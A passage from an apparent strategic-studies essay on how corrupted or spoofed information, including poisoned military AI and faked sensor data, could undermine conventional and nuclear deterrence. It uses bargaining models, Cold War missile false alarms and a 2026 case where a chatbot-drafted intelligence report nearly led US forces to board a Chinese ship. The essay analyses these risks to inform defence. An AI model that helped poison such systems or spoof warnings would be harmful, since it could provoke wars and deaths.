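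The false picture could also come from the defender's own secrecy. *Cyber Deception versus Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) contrasts nuclear weapons, which a state can brandish, with cyber operations, which work only while they stay hidden. States that hold such operations in reserve in case deterrence fails may therefore make that failure more likely. Conti's proposal to poison rivals' military AI in peacetime has this weakness, because the sabotage would help to win a war but can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. A defender that has secretly sabotaged the attacker's targeting software is stronger than it looks, so the attacker might put its chance of success at 0.60 when the true figure is 0.35.

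Secret alliances produce a similar problem. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, the political scientists Bas and Schub found that bargaining fails when a state has more hidden strength than its opponent expects. One of their examples is Serbia, which underestimated Austria-Hungary because it did not know that Austria-Hungary had a secret alliance with Germany.

The defender's mistakes fit Arif's claim better. An attacker that hopes for surrender has a reason to convince the defender that its defence is failing, perhaps by corrupting the system that counts its working radars and remaining interceptors. But the defender may strike first instead of surrendering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the defender would lose 100 if an attack succeeded and 50, in casualties and lost allies, if it struck first. It thinks an attack is 80% likely. If it correctly estimates that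 the attack would have a 35% chance of success, its expected loss from waiting is 28, and it waits. If false data raise its estimate to 70%, the expected loss from waiting appears to be 56, and striking first looks better.

If the defender thought an attack only 20% likely, its expected loss from waiting would be 14 even on the false data. A mistake about the balance is therefore much more dangerous when the defender already expects war, and false attack warnings could create that expectation. Such a mistake may be most dangerous where nuclear weapons back up a conventional defence. Wirtz notes that Pakistan has apparently planned to use battlefield nuclear weapons to stop an Indian armoured breakthrough. If so, a false report that the front had collapsed could lead Pakistan to use them.

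### Why governments struggle to correct each other

A defender that knows its rival is too optimistic could in principle tell it so. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains why this often fails. He starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting.

In his example, two states are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, fighting seems worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can give them both that much.

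The false estimate of 0.60 is less extreme than that. If it is applied to Fearon's example and the defender knows that the true figure is 0.35, the attacker expects fighting to be worth $40 and the defender expects it to be worth $45. Any split that gave the attacker between $40 and $55 would still suit both. A deal therefore remains possible, and the trouble comes from how much the attacker demands.

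In another of Fearon's models, one state seizes what it wants and the other must accept this or fight. The first state does best by taking exactly as much as its rival will tolerate. An attacker that believes in 0.60, and assumes that the defender agrees, will calculate that the defender would put up with losing $80. The defender will in fact put up with losing $55. The attacker takes $80 and gets a war it did not expect, whereas with accurate information it would have taken $55 and kept the peace. (Accurate information here protects the peace more than it protects the defender.)

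The defender can say it is stronger than the attacker thinks, but a weak defender would say the same, so the attacker learns little. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin had already told its ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Fearon finds that such warnings did little to change what German leaders believed.

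Proving a state's strength is more convincing than describing it, but the proof can reveal secrets on which that strength depends. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These estimates added up to well over 100%, and Fearon traces much of the gap to information that only Japan had. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much their largely untested army had improved. They were willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russia refused, expecting Japan to settle for less, and Japan could not credibly explain why that was a mistake.

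This happened without anyone tampering with Russian intelligence, but tampering could make such a gap harder to close. In Fearon's account, rational leaders know that their rivals have secrets and should treat their own estimates with some suspicion. A government that mistakes a planted figure for a direct observation has less reason to be suspicious.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts his conditions as necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If this is right, proving that a corrupted estimate had caused a war would be hard, even with both governments' full records.

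### Geist's case that doubt deters

The argument so far applies to an attacker that believes what its systems report. The main objection is that a government that knows its information may be corrupt will become more cautious. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes this case about nuclear weapons in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He was responding to a common fear that AI, fed by satellites, drones and undersea sensors, would let a country find and destroy all of its rival's missile launchers and submarines in a first strike. He thinks AI may do more to help the side that is hiding them.

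*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews the book and explains its argument that analysts need a theory of what is reliable to decide which data to ignore. Some of the data will be false, because of broken sensors or enemy disinformation, and more data of the same doubtful quality can't supply that theory.

The second difficulty is computational. Any set of sensor readings fits many possible arrangements of enemy forces. Further readings rule some of these out, but each must be reconciled with all the others, and the work can grow faster than the available computing power. Lin notes that this strictly applies to the worst case. Many real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough if the assumptions behind it are correct.

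Geist also expects that a country will build decoys and interfere with the searcher's sensors if it learns that its mobile missiles have become easier to find. It knows its own forces better than anyone, so it can test these measures against simulated attacks, while the searcher has to guess at them. Lin cites two precedents. Bombers responded to radar by flying low and scattering chaff, and ballistic missile designers responded to missile defences with multiple warheads and other penetration aids.

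AI could also improve the decoys. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, imagine "fog of war machines", software that automatically plans deception using decoys, fake signals traffic and carefully placed real equipment. The techniques that generate photographs of imaginary people could also generate the sensor signature of an imaginary missile launcher. Insight Turkey's review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* describes a related idea from the book, "engineered multistability", in which a state arranges its forces so that each sensor reading has several reasonable interpretations and the enemy can't confirm any of them.

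A country facing such a rival could never be confident that it had found every missile, so it should be afraid to strike first. There may be a further benefit, because Horowitz (2026) judges that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate.

In the attack model, the force of this objection depends on how much the attacker trusts the corrupted report. Suppose the attacker starts with the correct estimate of 0.35 and then receives the corrupted report of 0.60. If it gives the report a weight of w, between 0 for complete distrust and 1 for complete trust, its new estimate is 0.35 + 0.25w. This exceeds the cut-off of 0.5 only if w is above 0.6. An attacker that knows how easily someone could have tampered with the data might give the report a weight of 0.5, arrive at an estimate of 0.475, and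 decide not to attack.

### Distrust and honest displays of strength

This works only because the attacker's initial estimate was correct. Suppose instead that the attacker starts with an overoptimistic estimate of 0.55 and would attack on that basis. The defender then shows it genuine evidence that the figure is 0.35, perhaps by sinking a target ship in a public missile test. The attacker's new estimate is 0.55 − 0.20w, where w is its trust in the evidence, and it holds back only if w is above 0.25. If it has learned to treat every video and satellite image as a possible fake, w may be 0.2, which would leave its estimate at 0.51, and it would attack.

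Distrust can therefore cancel honest displays of strength as well as false reports of weakness. Moderate distrust still helps in this example, since any level of trust between 0.25 and 0.6 prevents attacks both by the government misled by a false report and by the government that was too optimistic from the start. That range shrinks as the optimistic government's initial confidence rises. If its confidence starts at 0.70, it must trust the genuine evidence above 0.57 to be deterred. If it starts at 0.75, the required trust rises to 0.625, which exceeds the 0.6 limit, so no single level of trust prevents both attacks.

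Much therefore depends on how optimistic leaders are before the evidence arrives. Jervis (1988) notes that excessive military optimism often accompanies the outbreak of war, and Mueller expects leaders who badly want a war to overrate their chances. Such leaders are also unlikely to distrust all reports equally. If everyone knows the data could be fake, a general who favours war can dismiss discouraging reports as deception and accept encouraging ones.

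AI may also make real strength harder to display. Lonergan points out that the opacity of AI systems and the incentive to keep them secret make it difficult to signal what they can do. A rival can watch a new destroyer on sea trials but cannot see that an algorithm for tracking submarines has improved. This is a problem for Australia, whose strategy depends partly on potential adversaries believing that its surveillance is effective.

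Corrupted information probably affects costly physical signals less. Fearon lists several that are more informative than announcements, including building weapons, mobilising troops and stationing them abroad. A brigade stationed beside a town for years is much harder to fake than a picture of one, which software can produce in an afternoon.

### From nuclear missiles to an invasion fleet

Geist's argument is strongest for nuclear weapons because a failed first strike would be so catastrophic. If V stays at 100 and S at 0 in the model, but L rises to 10,000 to represent the destruction of the attacker's cities, the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.99. An attacker that initially put its chance of success at 0.35, then received a report putting it at 0.999, would attack only if its trust in the report were nearly 0.99, so almost any doubt would prevent an attack.

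A conventional invasion has no such built-in caution. With a cut-off near 0.5, a government can have considerable doubt about success and still decide to attack. In this model, doubt alone doesn't lower the value of attacking. If the attacker thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55, its average estimate is still 0.35 and the attack is still worth −30. If it thinks 0.40 and 0.80 are equally likely, its average estimate is 0.60 and it attacks. Uncertainty deters such a government only if it dislikes uncertainty for its own sake, as the German generals of 1939 perhaps did.

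In a nuclear standoff, the country that wants to deter an attack hides its missiles, so better hiding strengthens deterrence, whereas in a conventional defence both sides hide and search. Better decoys protect the defender's mobile launchers, which helps denial, but they also help the attacker disguise an invasion fleet as an exercise. Mearsheimer said in 2018 that strategic surprise had become harder to achieve since the 1980s, mainly because countries had become better at penetrating each other's communications. Cheap and convincing fake signals could make it easier again.

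In an earlier article, Geist and Blumenthal accept much of this. They expect better deception to help sometimes attackers and sometimes defenders, and they describe countries that "can no longer gauge" the balance between offence and defence. They call this a formula for "a more jittery world", in which even sincere efforts at openness would be difficult because neither side could rule out a high-tech Potemkin village. Some officers are gloomier. Tucker (2026) attributes the warning in the headline *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* to a special operations leader.

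The nuclear argument seems to carry over to conventional denial only in part. It applies best to an attacker that needs near certainty before it acts, and to a defender whose strength lies in dispersed, hidden weapons, such as Taiwan's mobile anti-ship missiles. It applies poorly to a government that will accept even odds, or to a limited attack on a lightly defended border area, where the attacker needs to be right about only a few local facts.

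### Whether denial is more fragile than punishment

Wirtz calls conventional threats "contestable", a term he takes from the political scientist Richard Harknett. To carry out such a threat, a state has to fight through an enemy doing everything possible to stop it, so the enemy can always hope to prevent it. Wirtz regards large nuclear threats as essentially uncontestable. A one-megaton explosion in the air would promptly kill about half the people living within five miles, whatever their army was doing at the time.

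This difference affects how much error each kind of deterrence can tolerate. In the 1960s American planners wanted to be able to destroy 70% of Soviet industry and kill 30% of the Soviet population after a Soviet first strike. They calculated that this would take the equivalent of 440 one-megaton explosions, and they designed each of the three parts of the nuclear force (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) to deliver that much on its own. The Soviet Union could have underestimated the surviving American force by two-thirds and still expected that level of destruction. In the attack model, by contrast, an error of just over 15 percentage points is enough to change the attacker's choice from peace to war.

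Deterrence by denial relies on many estimates, which gives it some protection against error because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a battle forecast is the average of ten independent estimates, each typically wrong by 20 points in either direction. The average will typically be wrong by only about 6. But if the same corrupted model produced all ten, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and the forecast could be off by the full 20. A military that runs its whole forecast through one decision support system loses most of this protection.

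Deterrence by punishment is more sensitive to mistakes about will, because someone has to decide to retaliate after the attack has succeeded, when retaliation may bring further losses and can't restore what the attacker destroyed. 80,000 Hours quotes the researcher Sam Winter-Levy saying that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". An attacker can misjudge a rival's nerve even with accurate sensors. According to Wirtz, Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador before invading Kuwait that he did not fear a response, because Americans would not accept 10,000 casualties a day.

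A denial force already in place requires fewer decisions once an attack begins. Wirtz thinks a major Soviet attack on Western Europe would have fully engaged NATO's troops before higher headquarters could order them to fight. Mueller makes a similar argument about the Baltic states, where in 2018 Russia might have sent about 22 brigades against fewer than nine defending brigades. NATO could answer a quick Russian success with months of bombing and a counteroffensive, but this deters Moscow only if it believes the allies would keep fighting that long. Stronger forces at the border would make heavy losses certain from the start, so deterrence would depend less on how Moscow judges allied politics. Gerson, an American defence analyst, likewise treats preventing a quick fait accompli as central to modern conventional deterrence.

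(Mueller would class some of this as punishment, because an outnumbered force that can only make the attacker pay dearly is not actually denying it victory. A force of that kind also depends less on a close forecast of who wins.)

Denial is therefore more exposed to errors about forces, and punishment to errors about resolve. The systems to which militaries are now adding AI mostly track forces, such as where ships are, how many launchers still work and which radars are switched on, so corrupted information probably threatens denial more. Mueller's standard for a good conventional deterrent is that even a persuasive general or admiral should not be able to tell the potential attacker's leaders a convincing story about an easy victory. A false picture can undermine such a deterrent by making just one of these stories convincing, even if the defender has made all the others implausible.

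## How injected error affects attack warnings and red lines

An error that would do little harm in a long-term forecast can change a decision if it concerns whether an attack has begun, because there is much less time to catch it. A government that has miscounted its rival's ships usually has months to recount them, but one warned that missiles are already in the air has only minutes to check the warning.

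A state that fears attack must set a red line and a warning threshold in advance. The red line is an act by a rival that the state treats as a reason to use force or more force, such as a warship entering its territorial waters. The warning threshold is the amount of evidence of an attack that the state requires before it acts. A navy might have a strict red line and a high threshold, so that it fires on any intruder but only after two radars and a patrol aircraft have all detected it.

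### Missed attacks and false alarms

Lowering a warning system's detection threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. American warning satellites detect launches by the infrared light of burning rocket motors, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar light. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called the balance between missing launches and flooding the system with irrelevant detections "a continuing problem" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

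In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, about sensor readings or adjustments that involved no threat. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They also convened four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had never convened a missile attack conference, the level that includes the president.

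The Soviet Union set its warning threshold higher. According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, its warning system only had to detect an attack large enough to endanger the country's ability to retaliate, not isolated launches. A state that relies on deterrence by denial can't easily copy this, because the attack it fears might begin with a handful of missiles aimed at its radars.

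The right threshold also depends on what the state will do when the evidence reaches it. Suppose that acting needlessly costs F and that failing to act against a real attack costs M. If q is the chance that the attack is real, acting is better when qM exceeds (1 − q)F, which is the same as saying:

q > F / (F + M)

If M is 99 times as large as F, the state should act once the chance of attack passes 1%, but if M and F are equal, it should wait until the chance passes 50%. Because the ratio of M to F differs between responses, a sensible state has a separate threshold for each. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter, that bomber crews started their engines even on data known to be ambiguous. Starting the engines used some fuel and disrupted the crews' sleep. Sending the bombers to attack would have required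 many more steps and the approval of senior civilian and military leaders.

### What one alarm means, and two

The probability that an attack warning is correct depends on how common attacks are as well as on how good the sensor is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any warning period is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 quiet periods. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is only about 8.7%, though an operator might think it almost certain. Quiet periods are so much more common than attacks that even rare false alarms outnumber correct ones.

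The table shows what would happen over 100 million such periods, 10,000 of which contain an attack.

| Source of the alarm | Alarms during real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9,500 | 99,990 | 8.7% |
| Two independent sensors together | 9,025 | 100 | 98.9% |
| Two sensors that an adversary can trigger together | 9,025 | 100,090 | 8.3% |

A second sensor of the same quality raises the chance to 98.9%, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. Two such sensors give false alarms together in only one quiet period in a million.

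In the last row, an adversary can trigger both sensors at once, and does so with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per period. A double alarm now means an attack only 8.3% of the time, slightly less often than a single alarm did before the interference. But the operator sees the same two alarms as before, and if he doesn't know about the adversary, he still puts the probability of an attack at 98.9%. He might not notice the interference in the long-run record either, because each sensor's false-alarm rate has only doubled, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and detecting that could take thousands of periods.

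In a crisis, both attack and interference become more likely. If the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100 and the adversary interferes no more often than before, a double alarm is genuine about 90% of the time. If the adversary also interferes a hundred times more often, triggering both sensors in one period out of ten, that figure falls back to a little over 8%. The result depends on the ratio of spoofed to genuine double alarms. Nobody outside government is likely to know that ratio for real warning systems, and governments may not know it either.

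Designers of missile warning systems try to keep the sensors independent by using different physics. American satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars track the missile, a pairing that Hart and Goldwater call fundamental to the design. To deceive both, an adversary would have to imitate a rocket's heat in one place and then produce matching radar echoes along its path minutes later. Corrupting the computer that handles both sets of reports might be easier. In two of the three best-known false alarms of the Cold War, the error arose in the computers between the sensors and the command posts, and no adversary caused it.

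### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack intended for testing appeared on the live missile warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The system automatically passed it on to other command posts. Odom (1979) forwarded Brown's explanation for the president in a White House cover note, *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, and the staff could not tell at once that they were false. The picture was more convincing than earlier false warnings. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that it had the signature of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

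The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Some of their data bypassed NORAD's computers and went to the other command posts, where officers noticed within a minute that it did not match the warning. By Brown's account, officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time NORAD took to become confident that no attack was under way.

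Accounts of what the forces did in those minutes conflict. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert, whereas Kimball (2019) says bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown's version is probably more reliable because he was writing secretly to the president within two weeks of the event, although he also had reason to defend his department.

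The cause remained partly unclear after four months of tests. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both were to blame. If investigators with full access to the equipment couldn't settle that, a duty officer with six minutes could not have ruled out sabotage.

The false alarms of 1980 came from a faulty chip. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) reports that these messages had the form of real attack warnings, normally with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip began replacing zeros with 2s at random, the test messages appeared to report incoming missiles.

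The first false warning, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles, soon afterwards 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's screens, which received their data by another route, showed no attack, and the sensors had detected none. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce and differed between command posts. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

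The alert lasted 33 minutes, although everyone concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff, as was routine when such a conference was called, and took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault by running its equipment in the same configuration, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

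A real attack would have left little more time than this. Hart and Goldwater estimated that a Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched missile less. In October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile near Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom, then military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes".

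In another often-repeated story, Brzezinski was told at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were coming and was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called to cancel the warning. He knew Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the warning displays that month began in the early hours and showed 200 and 2,020 missiles.

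### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a bunker south of Moscow, checking warnings from a new satellite system, when the system reported the launch of one American missile, then others, up to five in total. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Their explanation is a reconstruction, but a careful one, and the satellite, the base and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded.

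Unlike the American computers, the Soviet sensor had detected something real, but the system misread it. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual. At first, this was weak evidence against an attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that the satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so the radars would have had nothing to detect for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack.

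Petrov judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which adds that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. His main reason was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system had flaws. Sweeney (2022) reports in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that he could relax only about 23 minutes after the alarm, when the missiles would have landed.

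Petrov's false alarm and the American one in 1979 were each caught by a check that happened to work against that particular error. Petrov's reasoning would have failed against the 1979 test data, which showed the kind of massive attack he expected. Checking other sensors exposed the test data, but it couldn't have helped Petrov much in his first five minutes.

Podvig explains that Soviet designers arranged the satellites' orbits so that several could watch the same area, which made the sun less likely to blind them all at once. But satellites of the same type in similar orbits are only partly independent. From 1984 the Soviet Union apparently kept another satellite in a very different position, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

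### From accidents to deliberate deception

None of the three false alarms was an injected error, and none involved machine learning, as Horowitz also points out about the 1983 alarm. They therefore don't show how often an adversary could plant a false warning, because a foreign intelligence service would have to break into a guarded command post to cause an error that a faulty chip already inside can cause by failing.

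The 1980 and 1983 false alarms may also make the checks look better than they would be against an intelligent opponent. In 1980 the missile counts on the screens were random, and in 1983 the system reported only five missiles, too few for a plausible attack. An adversary who knew this would fake more missiles and try to keep the counts the same on every screen. It would still have to deal with other sensors that detected nothing, which is much harder. The incidents are good evidence that independent sensors expose a false warning, but not that they would expose a deception designed to get past them.

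All three also happened in nuclear warning systems, which had specialised crews, several kinds of sensor and well-rehearsed procedures. A crew guarding an airfield with one radar and a data link has fewer ways to check a warning. A mistake there would usually do far less damage, but could be easier to cause.

Machine learning might reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect abnormal readings from a broken sensor.

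If better software cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of attack after a single alarm would rise from 8.7% to 49%. But if the same model interprets data from both sensors, their alarms are no longer independent. A flaw that made the model report an attack in both sets of data once in 1,000 quiet periods would reduce the chance of attack after a double alarm to 8.3%, the same as in the adversary example, even without any interference.

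Training such a model is also difficult. Horowitz notes that it would have to learn from simulations, because there is no large set of data on real nuclear attacks, and that adversaries or third parties might spoof it. A model trained on simulations could be especially likely to mistake a simulated attack, like the one in 1979, for a real one.

An AI system might also miss context that a person would use. On 5 October 1960, an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a large Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting the United Nations in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States implausible. Agahi doubts that AI systems would take enough account of such political facts.

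Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to use machine learning for something as dangerous as nuclear operations. If they are right, conventional forces will probably face these problems first.

### The pressure on denial forces to act early

Forces meant for denial usually have to be near the place an attacker wants to reach. A coastal missile battery must be close enough to hit the landing ships, which normally puts it within range of the attacker's missiles. If the battery is still in its garrison when those missiles arrive, it may never fire, so its commander wants to move it or use it before the first strike lands.

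Nuclear planners faced this problem early. According to documents collected by the National Security Archive, the scientist Jerome Wiesner observed in 1959 that detecting Soviet missiles at launch would give time to ready American ones "so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". Hart and Goldwater defended the Strategic Air Command's quick alerts on similar grounds, since bombers have only a few minutes to escape. But such speed leaves little time to find a mistake. Podvig writes that launching on warning requires almost automatic procedures, with perhaps no time to recognise a false alarm, let alone correct it.

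Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dispersing the coastal battery needlessly does 1 unit of harm and leaving it in its garrison during a real attack does 99. The commander should then disperse it if the chance of attack is above 1%. Firing at the approaching ships is a much graver step, because doing so by mistake starts a war. If that mistake does 100 units of harm and losing the battery before it fires also does 100, the commander should fire only if the chance of attack is above 50%.

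After a single alarm, with the chance of attack at 8.7%, the battery should disperse and hold its fire. After two independent alarms it should fire. If an adversary has triggered both, the true chance is 8.3% and the right response is again to disperse and hold fire, but a commander who believes 98.9% will fire. The injected error makes no difference to the cheap precaution and all the difference to the irreversible one. (Dispersal isn't entirely safe either, because the rival may take it for preparation to attack.)

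A more vulnerable force has a lower threshold for firing. If losing the battery unfired were twelve times as bad as firing by mistake, the threshold would fall to 7.7%, and a commander would fire after a single alarm even while correctly estimating that the attack was probably not real. An adversary would then need to fake the data from only one sensor. A denial force that can survive the first strike, because it has hardened shelters or spare batteries, loses less by waiting. It can therefore set a higher threshold, which makes it harder to provoke with false data.

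### Crossings that never happened and crossings nobody saw

False data can also mislead a state about whether a red line has been crossed, even when its sensors have detected a real event. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. American sensors detected the launches, but according to GAO, one missile's direction and trajectory seemed to project an impact point in the United States, which led to one of the four threat assessment conferences. For a while, the projected impact point determined whether the launch looked like training, which crosses no red line, or an attack on American territory, which does.

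An adversary could cause similar confusion by moving a real object on the screen instead of inventing one. The forged tracks of HMS Defender were easy to expose, but a smaller error might go unnoticed for longer. If a patrol ship is 13 nautical miles from a coast, shifting its displayed position two miles closer would put it inside the 12-mile territorial sea. A lookout or a patrol aircraft would confirm that the ship is there, but might not measure its position closely enough to notice the error.

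The false position might lead the coastal state to believe that the ship had crossed its red line. Or the ship's own receiver might be wrong, so that its captain enters the territorial sea while the display shows open water. Because the captain would have chosen the course without knowing where it led, any resulting clash would be inadvertent escalation, as Horowitz and colleagues define it.

Straying across a defended border can be fatal even when no adversary caused the error. In September 1983, the same month as Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after it entered Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

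Injected error can also hide a real crossing of a red line. If false data conceal an intruding aircraft, the defender doesn't respond, and a rival that meant the flight as a test may conclude that the defender won't enforce its red line and go further. When the defender discovers the intrusions, it might have several to answer at once and might respond more forcefully than it would have to the first. This sequence is hypothetical, but it would be particularly awkward for Australia, which wants rivals to expect to be detected.

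### When distrust hides a real attack

A state that fears spoofing can protect itself by demanding more evidence, but it then risks missing a real attack. Suppose nobody is interfering with the two sensors, but the defender believes an adversary triggers both once in 1,000 periods. When both sound, the true chance of attack is 98.9%, but the defender thinks it is 8.3%, so the coastal battery disperses and holds its fire. In this example, a real attack sets off both sensors 90% of the time, and the defender would discount the warning each time.

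A rival could encourage this belief without much effort. It could set off false alarms on quiet days until the defender stopped reacting, or let the defender discover that the rival had broken into its network. The rival would need patience and would run some risk, because any false alarm might provoke the response it was trying to discourage.

Ordinary faults can have the same effect. After the alarms of 1980, Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing officers to ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had raised a different concern after the 1979 incident, writing that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". The two concerns are compatible, since officers used to false alarms may handle the next false one carelessly and respond slowly to a real one.

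SAC raised its threshold after the 1980 alarms. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The new orders had him first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors in most conditions. That was a reasonable change after two false alarms in four days, but the comparison takes up some of the few minutes bombers have to escape.

Horowitz expects people to trust military AI too much at some times and too little at others. Early in a technology's life, they may overrate it and fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Later there may be "trust gaps", when the technology works better than its users believe. Operators could distrust a warning system for years after an embarrassing error, even if it had improved, because they would see few real attacks from which to learn that it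 had.

Requiring agreement between sensors also makes it easier to hide an attack. In the example, a defender that acts on an alarm from either sensor misses only 0.25% of attacks but has a false alarm in about 2 of every 1,000 quiet periods. One that waits for both sensors has a false alarm once in a million quiet periods but misses 9.75% of attacks. An adversary can provoke the first defender by triggering just one sensor, or surprise the second by blinding just one, and blinding a sensor is often easier than deceiving it.

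Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the false data of June 1980 well could also have handled a real attack that came after stray and erroneous data. They had noticed an "air of confusion" even after everyone agreed that the data were wrong. An attacker could create that situation on purpose by sending obviously false warnings, then launching real missiles while the officers were still looking for the fault.

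## Whether people catch the error before acting

Arif's argument also requires that nobody catches the false information before a commander acts on it. In the Cold War false alarms, trained crews caught the errors, but they were watching for one kind of event and knew that their equipment made mistakes. Many more people handle an intelligence report, and most of its readers never see the data behind it. In spring 2026, an intelligence report written with the help of a chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

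### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship. CNN first reported this on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account in full. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

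Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story that relied on four anonymous sources. Two of them said armed troops were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

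The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the mistake, while CNN's own wording credits officials. The difference matters because the analyst had already accepted the chatbot's answer and passed it on, so the first human check failed and a later one caught the error.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying and, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, did not specify where it was bound. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The most important gap for the fourth premise is that nobody has said publicly how the officials discovered the error, as Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. If a rule required someone to go back to the raw intelligence before any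 boarding, the same check should work next time, but a similar error may not be caught if this one was found only because one officer happened to have doubts.

Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst but not the people who later read the report, who apparently didn't know that a machine had produced its main finding. They trusted a familiar kind of document. Schuler (2026) similarly writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the sources.

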